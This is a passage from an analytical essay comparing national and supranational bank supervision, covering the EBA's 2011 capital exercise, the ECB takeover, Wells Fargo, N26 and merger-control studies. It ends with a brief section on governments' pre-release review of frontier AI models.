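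The rotation study gives strong evidence on those of the four questions where the scandals' evidence was weak. It shows that local supervisors were softer than outside ones on the same banks under the same rules, and it gives reasonable evidence of why. But none of these banks was a champion whose failure would embarrass a government. In 1996 the average bank that alternated between its state and the FDIC had assets of $95 million, and no bank with more than $10 billion could alternate between its state and the Federal Reserve. Both sets of examiners also answered to authorities within one country.

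Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless drew a lesson for Europe, which was then planning to move its large banks from national to central supervision. They expected national supervisors to be most lenient in bad times and toward banks too big for the local economy to lose, and they recommended tripwires that would let a more distant supervisor step in.

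## European banks under national and then central supervision

Two events in Europe allow a comparison like the American one, this time between national and European supervision of large banks. In 2011 the European Banking Authority (EBA) raised the capital requirement for large banks at short notice but let national supervisors decide how each bank could meet it. In 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks, while their smaller competitors stayed with national authorities.

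### A European requirement applied at home

On 26 October 2011, during the euro-area debt crisis, the EBA raised the required core tier 1 ratio from 5% to 9% for 61 banks and gave them until the end of June 2012 to comply. The ratio compares a bank's most reliable capital with its risk-weighted assets. The EBA chose the banks country by country, starting with the largest, until it had covered at least half of each national banking sector. It asked banks to rely first on retained profits, lower bonuses and new shares. But national supervisors approved each bank's plan, and the EBA did not specify how to enforce these requests.

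*Supranational Rules, National Discretion* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2024) compares 48 of these banks with 143 European banks outside the exercise. Between 2010 and 2012, both groups increased their regulatory capital, the capital that supervisors count, by about 16%. The outside banks did so by increasing their book equity, the owners' money as shown in the accounts, by 16.4%, while the banks in the exercise increased theirs by only 6.1%.

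Deductions explain the difference. Supervisors do not count all of a bank's book equity, because some of the assets behind it may be worth little when the bank is in trouble. One example is goodwill, the premium a bank paid when it bought another company. Another is deferred tax assets, which reduce future tax bills but are useful only if the bank makes a profit. The bank subtracts such items, so

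core tier 1 ratio = (book equity − deductions) / risk-weighted assets

Suppose a bank has €100 million of book equity, €40 million of deductions and €750 million of risk-weighted assets. Its ratio is 8%, and it needs another €7.5 million of capital to reach 9%. It could raise the money from shareholders, or cut its risk-weighted assets by about €83 million, for instance by lending less. With some help from its government, it could reduce its deductions instead:

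1. The government lets the bank swap €5 million of deferred tax assets for tax credits that the state guarantees. The credits do not depend on future profits, so the bank no longer has to deduct them.
2. The bank writes €10 million off its goodwill, and a change in tax law lets it set this loss against its taxable profit, which saves €3 million in tax. Book equity falls by €7 million, but deductions fall by €10 million.

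| € million | Book equity | Deductions | Regulatory capital | Core tier 1 ratio | Book equity / risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 40 | 60 | 8.0% | 13.3% |
| After the tax swap | 100 | 35 | 65 | 8.7% | 13.3% |
| After the goodwill write-off | 93 | 25 | 68 | 9.1% | 12.4% |

If its risk-weighted assets stay the same, the bank now meets the requirement with less book equity than it had before. The gain is real, since the state owes the bank money it could not have counted on, but it came from taxpayers rather than shareholders. The Spanish bank BBVA wrote €1.5 billion off its American business around this time, and the tax treatment raised its core capital by €400 million.

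### How much of the improvement was on paper

Gropp and colleagues compared banks within the same country and controlled for differences in size, profits and funding. They found that banks in the exercise cut their deductions by 11% of book equity relative to other banks. Banks that started with weaker capital cut them by more. No such gap opened in the two years before the exercise or the two years after it.

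The average core tier 1 ratio of banks in the exercise rose from 9.9% to 11.9%. Lower deductions accounted for 0.8 percentage points of the increase, and higher book equity and lower risk-weighted assets for about 0.6 each. The ratio of book equity to risk-weighted assets, the last column in the example, did not improve significantly compared with other banks. Investors did not seem to think the banks had become safer either. The price of insuring their debt against default moved in line with that of other banks, though only 11 banks outside the exercise had such prices.

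The average bank in the exercise was about 18 times as large as the average bank outside it, which makes the two groups hard to compare. When Gropp and colleagues looked only at banks in the size range where the groups overlapped, the estimate was about as large but narrowly missed statistical significance.

The results also varied by country. Compared with banks elsewhere in the exercise, Portuguese banks cut their deductions by an extra amount equal to almost half of their book equity, and Italian banks by an extra amount equal to about a quarter. Without these two countries, the average effect was much smaller and no longer significant once the economists allowed for differences between banks, although weakly capitalised banks across Europe still cut their deductions.

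National measures explain much of this. In Italy, Portugal and Slovenia the state supported banks through hybrid securities (part debt, part equity), which counted as core tier 1 capital but not as book equity. In July 2011 an Italian decree changed the tax treatment of goodwill, and Intesa Sanpaolo reported that this raised its capital ratio by about half a percentage point. Another decree that December turned deferred tax assets into guaranteed credits, as in the example.

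Gropp and colleagues call all of this forbearance, though the term usually means a supervisor's choice not to apply a rule, and here governments changed the laws and provided the money. Hybrid securities can also bring in cash that absorbs losses, so they are more than an accounting device. Italy issued the goodwill decree more than three months before the EBA announced the exercise, so the decree cannot have been a response to it. The study gives good evidence that national authorities made a common requirement easier for their own banks to meet, but its evidence about supervisors is narrower. Supervisors approved the plans, so they knew how each bank meant to reach 9%, and they evidently accepted plans that relied on lower deductions.

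### The transfer to the European Central Bank

Euro-area governments agreed on a common supervisor in June 2012. The ECB has directly supervised the largest banks since 4 November 2014. It began with about 130 banks, which held some 85% of the euro area's banking assets. A bank generally qualified if it had more than €30 billion in assets, or assets worth at least 20% of its home country's annual output. The same rules still applied to large and small banks, but the ECB now decided how to apply them to the large ones.

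A joint team supervises each of these banks. Its coordinator cannot come from the bank's home country, but national supervisors also sit on the team. The ECB underestimated the work and was short of staff at first, so the teams for its smaller banks were mostly national officials.

Before taking over supervision, the ECB carried out an asset quality review, which examined whether banks' loans and other assets were worth what their books claimed. A new supervisor has good reason to do this, because it will take the blame for losses its predecessors overlooked. But banks knew the review was coming. An early draft of *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2020) cites research by Abbassi and colleagues, who found that banks sold risky assets before the 2014 review and bought them back after passing. Even an outside examiner with no loyalty to the banks can therefore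 overestimate their health if it announces its review in advance.

The review also makes the transfer harder to study, because a bank that became more cautious in 2014 may have been responding to a one-time examination rather than to a new supervisor. *Supranational Supervision*, the most precise study of the transfer, addresses this by repeating its main test without the period between the announcement and the start of ECB supervision, and it still finds the effect.

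### One borrower, two supervisors

Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, used the credit register of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, which records who has lent how much to whom. They studied the 43 German banks that calculated risk weights with their own models. The ECB took over 29 of them, by the paper's classification, and the other 14 stayed with the Bundesbank and BaFin. (Elsewhere the paper counts 21 German banks under the ECB, without explaining the difference.)

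Under this method, a bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within the next 12 months. A higher estimate gives the loan a higher risk weight, so the bank needs more capital. Banks therefore gain from optimistic estimates. The supervisor approves each model, reviews it every year and can order the bank to make it more cautious. If two banks lend to the same firm, their estimates should on average agree, because both are predicting the same event.

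The main equation, slightly simplified, is

risk weight(i, j, t) = a(i, j) + b(j, t) + δ × moved(i) × after(t) + error(i, j, t)

for bank i's loan to firm j in quarter t. As in the American equation, the constants remove other influences, here whatever is permanent between that bank and that firm, a(i, j), and whatever happens to the firm in that quarter, b(j, t). The term moved(i) is 1 for banks that went to the ECB, and after(t) is 1 once it had taken over. The coefficient δ is the change that came with the new supervisor.

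Suppose a large bank and a small one both lend to a machine maker. In 2013 the large bank gives the loan a weight of 42% and the small one 50%. By 2016 the machine maker has had some bad years, and the weights are 55% and 56%. The small bank's weight rose by 6 points, which reflects the firm's troubles. The large bank's rose by 13, so the extra 7 points are due to its change of supervisor.

Haselmann and colleagues found that risk weights rose by 7.1 percentage points more (standard error 2.7) at banks that moved to central supervision than at other banks. The weights at the banks that moved had averaged about 47%, so these banks needed roughly 15% more capital for the same loan. Their estimates of the probability of default also rose by 4.1% relative to those of the other banks. Losses on the loans did not change, so the loans had probably not become riskier. Excluding banks whose supervisory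 teams consisted mostly of national officials, the increase in risk weights was 8.4 points.

The banks that moved to central supervision were much larger, with average assets of €205 billion against €24 billion for those that stayed under national supervision. But the effect also appeared, at 4.1 points, among banks with less than €50 billion, and there was no effect around an invented threshold of €15 billion. A further test compared banks of similar size whose supervisory teams had different shares of German staff, and again found higher risk weights where there were fewer Germans. This test is less convincing because the shares differed by only about 3% and the paper describes the two groups inconsistently.

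The years before the transfer are more useful for judging the national supervisors. Between 2012 and 2014 the larger banks reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than the smaller banks for the same firm, although the German authorities supervised both groups. The larger banks also lost about 0.6 percentage points more on these loans. From 2015 to 2017 there was no significant difference in risk weights or default estimates.

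Part of the earlier gap in risk weights may have had a cause other than leniency. The large banks' estimates of default were only about 2% lower, too little to explain most of the gap. The rest must have come from other inputs, such as the share of a loan the bank expects to recover after a default. Large banks are more likely to have permission to estimate these inputs themselves, and they may have had better collateral. Their higher losses make better collateral a less likely explanation, but don't rule it out.

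On the first two of the four questions, the German authorities had the information and the power to act. The Bundesbank ran the register from which the economists later calculated the gap, and supervisors could have ordered the large banks to use more cautious models. On the third, the comparison suggests, more strongly than any of the scandals do, that a national authority was softer on its large domestic banks than on its smaller ones.

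### What a distant supervisor does not know

A risk model should also rank borrowers correctly, giving the highest estimates to the firms that later default. The accuracy ratio measures this, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one no better than chance. Haselmann and colleagues calculated it for the smaller banks and for the ECB banks whose teams included many outsiders.

| Banks | Before the transfer | After the transfer |
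|---|---|---|
| Under national supervision throughout | 0.518 | 0.585 |
| Moved to the ECB, with more outsiders on the team | 0.634 | 0.614 |

The large banks' models still ranked borrowers better than the smaller banks' did, but their lead fell from 0.116 to 0.029. They became worse at telling the safer borrowers apart, and the spread of their estimates shrank by 6% relative to the smaller banks.

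If one firm has a 0.5% chance of default and another 1.5%, and a bank's model estimates 1% for both, the average is right, but the bank holds too much capital against the safe firm and too little against the risky one. It therefore has less reason to prefer the safe one. Haselmann and colleagues conclude that the national supervisors were better informed than the ECB, which tended to ask for more cautious estimates. More cautious estimates correct a bias towards large banks even if the supervisor knows little about their customers.

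This is a drawback of moving supervision further away, though its size is uncertain. The paper gives no margin of error for the accuracy ratios, and the smaller banks may have improved simply because they had more room to. The data end in 2017, three years after the ECB began supervising with too few staff, so some of the loss may have been temporary. But there is similar evidence from the United States, where Gopalan and colleagues (2021) found that banks became more likely to fail after supervisors closed field offices.

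In the German data, the correction in risk weights was larger for banks whose joint teams had fewer national officials. Those banks' models lost a little accuracy, while models under purely national supervision improved. The ECB could not easily make a strong correction while keeping the local knowledge that joint teams are supposed to preserve.

### Lending after the transfer

Stricter supervision also changed who lent to whom. In Germany, the banks that moved to the ECB cut their lending to a given firm by about 10% relative to banks under national supervision, and by about 15% if the firm was riskier. They also got rid of low-rated corporate bonds, many of which ended up with smaller banks. Afterwards, firms that had borrowed only from the large banks had about 10% less debt, 5% lower sales and 2.5% fewer employees than firms that had borrowed only from small ones.

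Risk thus moved to the banks with the more lenient supervisor. That may be an improvement, because authorities can close a small bank more easily than a large one, but small banks may also be worse at managing risky loans. A central supervisor that covers only the largest firms will shift some of the risk to firms it does not supervise.

In *Banking supervision, monetary policy and risk-taking* (2019), Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues studied lending in 15 European countries between 2012 and 2017. They found that ECB supervision reduced credit to firms that were behind on their loans. A standard fall in a firm's credit quality cut its credit by about 8% in countries hit hard by the debt crisis, such as Italy and Spain, and by about 5% elsewhere. Firms without overdue loans received 11% to 15% more credit. Three of the four economists were assessing their own employer, the ECB, but they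 also used a check from outside the euro area, where supervision had not changed.

The increase in credit to healthy firms seems to contradict the German finding that banks under the ECB lent less, but the two studies define risk differently and cover different countries. Altavilla and colleagues looked at whether a firm had overdue loans, while the German study used the banks' own estimates of future default, which can be high even for a firm that is up to date with its payments. Weak banks sometimes keep lending to firms that can't repay, to avoid admitting a loss, and a supervisor who stops this frees money for better borrowers. There was probably less of this lending to stop in Germany, which had a healthy economy in these years and small banks eager to lend.

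Haselmann and colleagues also found no sign that the ECB treated banks in the crisis countries differently, whereas Altavilla and colleagues found stronger effects there. Outside Germany, however, Haselmann and colleagues had only each bank's average risk weight, which is a poor guide to whether the bank is still lending to firms in arrears.

The newest study covering a longer period is Baum, Ludolph and Tonzer (2026), *The Single Supervisory Mechanism, Loan Growth vs. Volatility, and Granular Risk Spillovers*, a June working paper in a University of St Andrews series. It followed banks in 18 euro-area countries from 2010 to 2021, including 126 supervised by the ECB. Banks under the ECB had higher capital ratios and were further from insolvency. Their lending fluctuated less from year to year and may have grown more slowly, though the slower growth was not significant in the main test. Baum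 and colleagues call this part of their analysis descriptive rather than causal, because banks did not come under the ECB at random after 2014. However, they found no such pattern when they treated large banks under national supervision as if they had moved to the ECB.

Baum and colleagues also found that banks still under national supervision lent more in countries where the ECB supervised a larger share of the banking system. They attributed this to greater stability spreading to other banks. The German evidence suggests that these banks may instead have been taking on risky customers whom the large banks had dropped. Baum and colleagues used banks' annual accounts, which don't identify the borrowers, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

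### Which banks were favoured, and why

The studies agree more on whether supervisors were lenient than on which banks benefited. In the 2011 capital exercise, the largest bank in each country cut its deductions by less than other banks, which Gropp and colleagues take as evidence against capture by national champions. The German supervisors favoured large banks over small ones. Altavilla and colleagues found that the transfer to central supervision had much stronger effects on very large banks, such as those with more than €300 billion in assets, but no stronger effect on the largest bank in each country.

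These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies use different definitions of a large bank. The capital exercise covered the largest banks in every country, so testing whether the very largest was treated most favourably mainly compares it with the second and third largest. Such a test could miss a favour that all of them received. A country's largest bank may also be small by European standards but still a champion at home, so the Europe-wide results count against the idea that local importance alone earned leniency. The German results show that the broader group of large banks did receive it.

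The motive is less clear still. Gropp and colleagues tested several explanations for why banks in some countries cut their deductions more.

| Possible explanation | What they measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a credit squeeze | Share of banks expecting to tighten their lending standards | Larger cuts where more banks expected to tighten |
| Discretion | Supervisors' legal powers to intervene | Larger cuts where supervisors had more power |
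| Empty treasury | Current account balance as a share of output | Little or no evidence |
| Elections | National election within 12 months | No effect |

The credit squeeze is the explanation with the most support. Where the share of banks expecting to tighten credit was ten percentage points higher, banks cut their deductions by a further 5% of book equity. This explanation also fits the American finding that state examiners were most lenient when local unemployment was high. But Gropp and colleagues warn against a strong causal reading, because their sample covers only 18 countries. Italy had the highest score for expected tightening and some of the largest cuts, so it may account for much of the link.

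Haselmann and colleagues came closer to blaming the supervisors. They reasoned that officials worried about the local economy would be lenient toward troubled banks, while officials hoping for jobs or open to lobbying would be lenient toward large ones. German supervisors had treated banks with high and low loan losses alike, so the economists appear to favour self-interest as the explanation. This does not follow, because an official worried about the economy might also spare a large bank, whose lending matters more. The test also counted a bank as troubled if its losses were above the median. Half of all banks meet that definition, so the result is weak evidence of how supervisors would treat a bank near failure. The economists did not observe officials' careers or lobbyists' visits.

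Supervisors' abilities may also have differed between countries. Altavilla and colleagues found that ECB supervision reduced risky lending most where public institutions were weak, regardless of the state of the country's finances. Baum and colleagues found that the restraining effect on lending was larger where fewer national supervisors had postgraduate degrees or where they received less training, though these results were only weakly significant. Some apparent leniency may therefore have been a lack of skill, which more training could fix without moving decisions abroad. Altavilla and colleagues had loan data from 15 countries that could show how far national supervisors differed, but confidentiality rules let them publish results only for groups of countries.

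## What the cases share, and the cases that point the other way

The European studies could measure leniency across many banks but not explain it, while the inquiries into scandals could explain it only in individual cases. The table answers the four questions about the home supervisor in each of six cases and shows who exposed the problem.

| Case | Did it know? | Could it act? | Was it softer than with others? | Most likely reason | Who exposed the problem |
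|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsbanki's Icesave | Yes about the deposits and the run, probably not about the loans | Partly | Unknown, though the British host was far stricter | Weak capacity, later fear of a collapse | Analysts, the British press, the British host supervisor |
| Wirecard | Of the allegations, but not that they were true | Partly, through FREP | Unknown | Distrust of critics, poor coordination | The Financial Times, whistle-blowers, short sellers |
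| Danske's Estonian branch | It had warnings from 2007, but probably not the scale | Yes | Unknown | Split responsibility, trust in the bank | Russia's central bank, an employee, a bank that processed its payments |
| Credit Suisse | Yes | Yes, but it could not impose fines | Unknown, though the Swiss central bank wanted stricter rules | Open relief, by FINMA's account part of a bargain | FINMA itself; a parliamentary inquiry brought out the size of the relief |
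| HSBC | Yes, by 2012 | Only by persuading the Americans | Some signs | Stated fear of a financial crisis | American authorities |
| A crypto firm in Malta | Of some open problems | Yes | Unknown | Possibly competition for firms | ESMA's reviewers |

The supervisors all tended to rely on what the firms told them. The Danish FSA put Estonia's questions to Danske and passed on the answers, FREP asked Wirecard to explain its own accounts, and the FME vouched for Landsbanki based on the bank's half-year results. They gave less weight to critics abroad. Cultural capture could explain this without any corruption.

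*Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), a set of slides on American bank failures, shows why it is risky to trust a bank's own figures. Banks that go on to fail make sizable revisions to the equity they first reported. The slides also show that a bank's closure almost never surprises its supervisors, and that failing banks are commonly already under a public enforcement action, though the most drastic measures are rare. So when an inquiry finds that the supervisor "knew", the same is true of most failed banks, including those that nobody favoured.

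No single remedy would have worked in all six cases. More inspectors might have helped the FME but not FINMA, which knowingly granted its filter. A clearer division of duties might have helped in Tallinn and in Germany, but Malta had a single authority with enough staff and a complete file.

Outsiders exposed the problem in five of the six cases. Many of them had something to gain, whether a trading profit, a story or the safety of their own country's savers. But some outsiders with no national stake in the firm, including the Dutch central bank and Estonia's Finantsinspektsioon, missed the problem or let it grow. They lacked that motive for leniency, but they had no added reason to look harder.

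### Wells Fargo's seven years without growth

Home supervisors have also imposed severe penalties on large domestic banks. In 2016 the public learned that Wells Fargo, one of the four largest US banks, had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and more scandals followed. On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond the $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017 (Schroeder and LaCapra 2018, *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*).

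The bank could still take deposits and make loans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018). The bank agreed to replace four directors within the year, and every sitting director had to sign the order. The limit would stay until the bank had sufficiently improved its governance and risk controls.

Almost everyone underestimated the penalty. Wells Fargo expected it to cut its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million. According to Levitt's *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*, executives thought they could finish the required work in about a year, and more analysts upgraded the bank than downgraded it in the following months. The bank then kept finding new faults. At one branch, a manager found a heap of unopened deposit bags in a closet. They had piled up because Wells Fargo had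 no adequate system for checking that staff processed them promptly.

Levitt put the missed profits at about $36 billion by early 2025, nearly nineteen times what HSBC paid in its 2012 settlement. The estimate applies Wells Fargo's profit margins to the revenue it would have earned if its balance sheet had grown as fast as its main rivals'. The Daily Upside's *Unshackled Wells Fargo Fights to Regain Momentum Lost in Penalty Box* cites a later Bloomberg figure of $39 billion. Both figures are probably too high, because they assume that a disgraced bank would have grown as fast as its competitors. But Wells Fargo clearly grew more slowly. Large American rivals expanded their assets by between 18.5% and 141.8% over the period, according to *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*, while Wells Fargo's barely grew.

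The limit also hurt people outside the bank. When the government launched emergency loans for small businesses in the pandemic, Wells Fargo said it could arrange only $10 billion before reaching the limit. The Federal Reserve agreed to a narrow, temporary exception, but the bank had arranged only about $120 million by the time the programme's first $349 billion ran out. American state examiners had tended to soften when the local economy was weak, whereas the Federal Reserve kept the general limit in place through a national emergency.

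The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the limit on 3 June 2025, after seven years and four months, and kept the rest of the order in force. It said Wells Fargo had met the conditions, including an outside review of its reforms. By then the Trump administration was in office, and many people expected it to ease regulation. Sheila Bair, the former FDIC chairman, had told Levitt she hoped the decision would not be political. The timing is somewhat reassuring, because the bank had submitted the outside review by September 2024, before the presidential election.

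### What the supervisors missed before 2016

Wells Fargo is a weaker counter-example than the penalty suggests, because its supervisors had failed for years to follow up on warnings. One of them, the OCC, examined its own conduct in *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017). In January 2010, its examiners asked a senior executive about 700 whistle-blower complaints that employees were gaming the bank's sales incentives. She replied that the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which it then investigated. The reviewers found no evidence that the examiners looked for the cause of the complaints.

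From early 2010 at the latest, the OCC's team received the same internal reports as the bank's board. Violations of sales rules were the largest category of complaint in these reports. The Los Angeles Times wrote about the bank's sales practices in October and December 2013. In January 2014 the OCC told the bank that it had found nothing in the incentive programme that would encourage aggressive selling. Its examiners had not tested any of the employees' allegations, and they mentioned limited staff in their internal memo. Between 2012 and 2016 the team received 14 whistle-blower cases about sales practices and kept no documents on eight of them.

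For an earlier examination of pay, the OCC's team had relied on interviews with managers, the bank's own audits and work by the Federal Reserve, much as the Danish and Estonian supervisors had relied on each other. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2021) also concluded that the OCC could have acted sooner.

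Up to 2016, the story resembles the European scandals, but the response was tougher once the public knew. This was easier because the bank was solvent, a limit on growth is much less likely to start a panic than a threat to the bank's licence, and the victims were American voters. The case shows that a home supervisor will hurt a very large domestic bank, but it is weak evidence of what happens when the victims live abroad.

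It may not be typical of American supervision either. Brookings researchers counted 81 Federal Reserve enforcement actions a year in 2017–2019 and 42 a year in 2023–2025, according to Banking Dive, while the OCC's rose slightly, from 91 to 95. The researchers suspect lax enforcement, though the banks may also have broken fewer rules.

### BaFin and N26

BaFin's treatment of N26, a Berlin online bank, is a closer comparison with Wirecard because the supervisor is the same. N26 was one of Europe's most valuable financial start-ups. In May 2021, eleven months after Wirecard's insolvency, BaFin ordered N26 to correct weaknesses in its defences against money laundering, and in June it fined the bank €4.25 million for filing many suspicious transaction reports late.

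In October BaFin went much further, limiting N26 to 50,000 new customers a month, capping its exposure to mortgage-backed loans at €500 million, and appointing a special commissioner to monitor the repairs. According to BaFin's press release *N26 Bank GmbH* (2021), the bank's rapid growth had caused failings in its management of computer systems and outside contractors. N26 had been adding 170,000 customers a month, according to Banking Dive. BaFin later eased the limit to 60,000 and lifted it on 1 June 2024, after about two years and seven months. If the earlier pace had held, the limit prevented more than three million sign-ups.

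N26 said it had invested more than €100 million in compliance, infrastructure and staff. Its chief executive, Valentin Stalf, claimed that the true cost "surely amounts to billions of euros" because the bank's valuation had fallen, but he was guessing at what investors would otherwise have paid. N26 closed its American business less than three months after the limit began, and said it did so to concentrate on Europe.

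The limit did not solve the problem. Just before lifting it, BaFin fined N26 another €9.2 million for late reports in 2022, when the special commissioner was already in place. In December 2025 BaFin found that the bank still lacked a proper business organisation. Banking Dive reported that BaFin had demanded more capital and appointed a second monitor, and RTÉ that it had banned the bank from offering new mortgages in the Netherlands. By then N26 had spent hundreds of millions of euros on its controls, according to Bloomberg's *N26 Hit With BaFin Monitor in Fresh Setback for Digital Lender* (2025).

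Shareholders eventually pushed out N26's two founders, which BaFin had not done. According to dpa's *N26-Mitbegründer zieht sich aus operativem Geschäft zurück*, many investors wanted them replaced because of the repeated trouble with BaFin. Stalf stepped down in September 2025, and Maximilian Tayenthal stepped down as joint chief executive at the end of the year.

BaFin was much harder on N26 than it had been on Wirecard, perhaps because the Wirecard scandal had embarrassed it in 2020. If so, the severity may fade with the memory. But BaFin could also establish N26's faults by counting late reports, whereas at Wirecard somebody had to find out whether companies in Dubai and Manila had any customers. It supervised N26 as a bank, with all the powers that go with a banking licence, but shared the checking of Wirecard's accounts with FREP. N26 was also a start-up, which is easier to restrain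 than a DAX company like Wirecard.

### Studies that looked for favouritism

Individual cases can't show whether tough or lenient treatment is normal. The largest search for national bias concerns mergers. Big mergers that affect the European market need the European Commission's approval, even when both firms are foreign. In 2001 the Commission blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, which American authorities had approved, and American politicians accused it of protecting European companies.

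In *Is EU Merger Control Used for Protectionism?*, Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick examined more than 5,000 mergers reported to the Commission between 1990 and 2014. They recorded the nationality of buyer and target and compared deals that were similar in value and other respects. The Commission challenged foreign purchases of European companies as often as comparable deals or slightly less often, whereas protectionism should have led it to challenge them more. Dozens of variations on the test found no sign of protectionism either. The three wrote on ProMarket, an economics website, that they had not conclusively proved its absence but had shifted the burden of proof to those who allege it.

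*Market reactions to European merger regulation* (Aktas, de Bodt and colleagues, 2011) used a sharper test on fewer deals. When two firms announce a merger, their rivals' share prices tend to fall if investors expect tougher competition. A protectionist regulator would intervene mainly against foreign buyers whose deals hurt European rivals. An earlier study by three of the four economists, covering 290 deals from 1990 to 2000, had found that the more European rivals' shares fell, the more likely the Commission was to intervene against a foreign buyer. In the 2011 paper's 184 deals from 2001 to 2007, the link was no longer significant.

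The two results are compatible. An average over all foreign buyers and 25 years can miss a bias that affected only the few buyers who threatened domestic firms, or one that ended after ten years. Aktas and colleagues trace the change to 2002, when a European court annulled three of the Commission's prohibitions and criticised its economics. A 2004 reform added a chief economist and panels to argue against each case team's conclusions. The later sample is small, so a weaker bias could have continued undetected.

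Merger control differs from bank supervision in ways that probably help limit leniency. The Commission publishes its decisions, companies can challenge them in court, and no single government controls it. Bank supervisors work largely in private, and a foreign saver cannot challenge a home supervisor's leniency in court before the bank fails.

Two studies of American bank enforcement do find favouritism. *Deconstructing the liability of foreignness* covers 189 foreign banks operating in the United States and reports that regulators started more enforcement actions against them, on average, than against domestic banks. Foreign banks may have broken more rules, though, as HSBC did. *Does political influence distort banking regulation?* partly avoids this problem by comparing American banks with one another between 2000 and 2015. A bank was less likely to receive a formal enforcement action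 if a politician from its home state chaired a congressional committee that dealt with banking or finance. Committee chairs change with elections and seniority, which have little to do with how well a state's banks behave, so political influence is a plausible explanation.

### What a list of collapses leaves out

Critics of European merger control argued from a handful of blocked deals. According to Aktas and colleagues, the Commission prohibited 21 of the more than 4,700 proposals it received between September 1990 and June 2011. Debates about lenient supervisors also rely on a few cases, but nobody can count the supervisory cases that went well.

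Parliaments appoint inquiries after a bank collapses, but not when a supervisor's private letter persuades a bank to raise capital and the bank survives. Even investors often can't tell what a supervisor has imposed. Levitt describes an analyst asking Citigroup's chief executive in October 2024 whether her bank was secretly under a limit like Wells Fargo's. She answered vaguely at first, and the bank's shares had fallen 5% by the time she denied it.

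An example with invented numbers shows how far this can mislead. Suppose supervisors shield 10 of 100 large firms. The shielded firms put off dealing with their problems, so 4 eventually collapse. Of the 90 that supervisors treat properly, 6 collapse anyway through fraud or bad luck.

| Invented example | Collapse | Survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Not shielded | 6 | 84 | 90 |
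| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Ten collapses lead to ten inquiries, four of which find that supervisors shielded the firm. Anyone who reads only the inquiries will conclude that supervisors shield 40% of large firms, when the true figure is 10%. Hindsight can also lead investigators to mistake honest errors for favours. If they do so in two of the other six collapses, the apparent rate rises to 60%.

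The same ten reports leave out 6 of the 10 shielded firms because those firms recovered, found a buyer or have not yet failed. An estimate based on collapses can therefore overstate how common shielding is even though it misses most cases of it.

The estimate can also be too low. It is too high only if shielded firms collapse more often than others, and they may collapse less often, because forbearance sometimes works or a government rescues the firm. Suppose instead that supervisors shield 30 of the 100 firms, and that 2 of those collapse, along with 8 of the other 70. Shielded firms are then 2 of the 10 that collapsed, so an estimate based on the inquiries would be 20%, when the true share is 30%.

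The first version seems more accurate for small American banks, because failures were more common in states whose examiners were most lenient by federal standards. The second is more plausible for the largest banks, because governments seldom let them collapse and a rescue may spare their supervisors a full inquiry. So the evidence on national champions could overstate the problem among medium-sized firms and understate it among the biggest.

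The counter-examples are also a selected group. The Wells Fargo and N26 cases are well known because the supervisors announced the restrictions. A bank that persuaded its supervisor not to impose similar restrictions would appear in neither group of cases.

### What the natural experiments add

Natural experiments avoid much of this problem because banks enter the sample whether or not they fail. The American rotation covered thousands of banks, and the German credit register recorded loans by healthy lenders as well as weak ones. Researchers can use such data to fill in the column that reads "unknown" for most of the scandals and to estimate the size of the leniency.

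Local supervision can also be stricter than national supervision. Lambert and Wagner (2023) studied a reform in China that moved the supervision of some bank branches from the national to the city level. Those branches became 50% to 74% more likely to face an enforcement action and lent more cautiously, whereas favoritism toward local interests would have weakened enforcement. The paper concludes that local supervisors' better information outweighed their bias.

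This is the opposite of the American result, and the setting may explain part of the difference. The Chinese reform concerned branches, and an official who punishes a branch does not put a whole bank at risk. More enforcement also does not necessarily mean better enforcement. But the result is evidence against a general rule that supervisors become more lenient as they get closer to the firm. Closeness gives supervisors knowledge of the firm as well as sympathy for it, and which matters more seems to depend on the bank and on who bears the consequences of enforcement.

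All these comparisons measure only the difference between two supervisors, so they miss any leniency the two share. If a bank deserves a 4 and both state and federal examiners give it a 2, the gap is zero. The risk of shared leniency is greatest for a bank that matters to the whole country.

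## How governments have treated their own AI labs

Economists can compare how two supervisors treated the same bank because supervisors leave behind ratings, licence files and capital decisions. Governments have made very few such decisions about frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. As of December 2026, no state appears to require approval before a company trains one, and only China in practice requires something like approval before release. Where no licence is required, researchers cannot test whether a government grants licences too easily. They can study only whether it favours its labs in other ways and whether its evaluators are strong enough to refuse a licence.

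| | Before release | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| China, rules in force since 2023 | The company assesses its service's security and files it with the internet regulator before opening it to the public | The regulator, by not accepting the filing |
| European Union, AI Act | The developer notifies the European Commission within two weeks of crossing a threshold of computing power, and assesses the model's risks | The Commission, which can demand that the developer withdraw a model |
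| United States, executive order of June 2026 | The developer may offer the government up to 30 days' access | Nobody, under this order |
| United States, American AI Security Act (a bill) | The National Security Agency reviews the model for 30 days, or 60 with an extension | The government, unless it misses its deadline |
| United States, Anthropic's draft bill | Private evaluators assess the lab and its models periodically | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

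### A review that American labs may decline

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most powerful models before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order gives agencies no authority to require a licence, preclearance or permit, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump planned to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser, the venture capitalist David Sacks, raised concerns.

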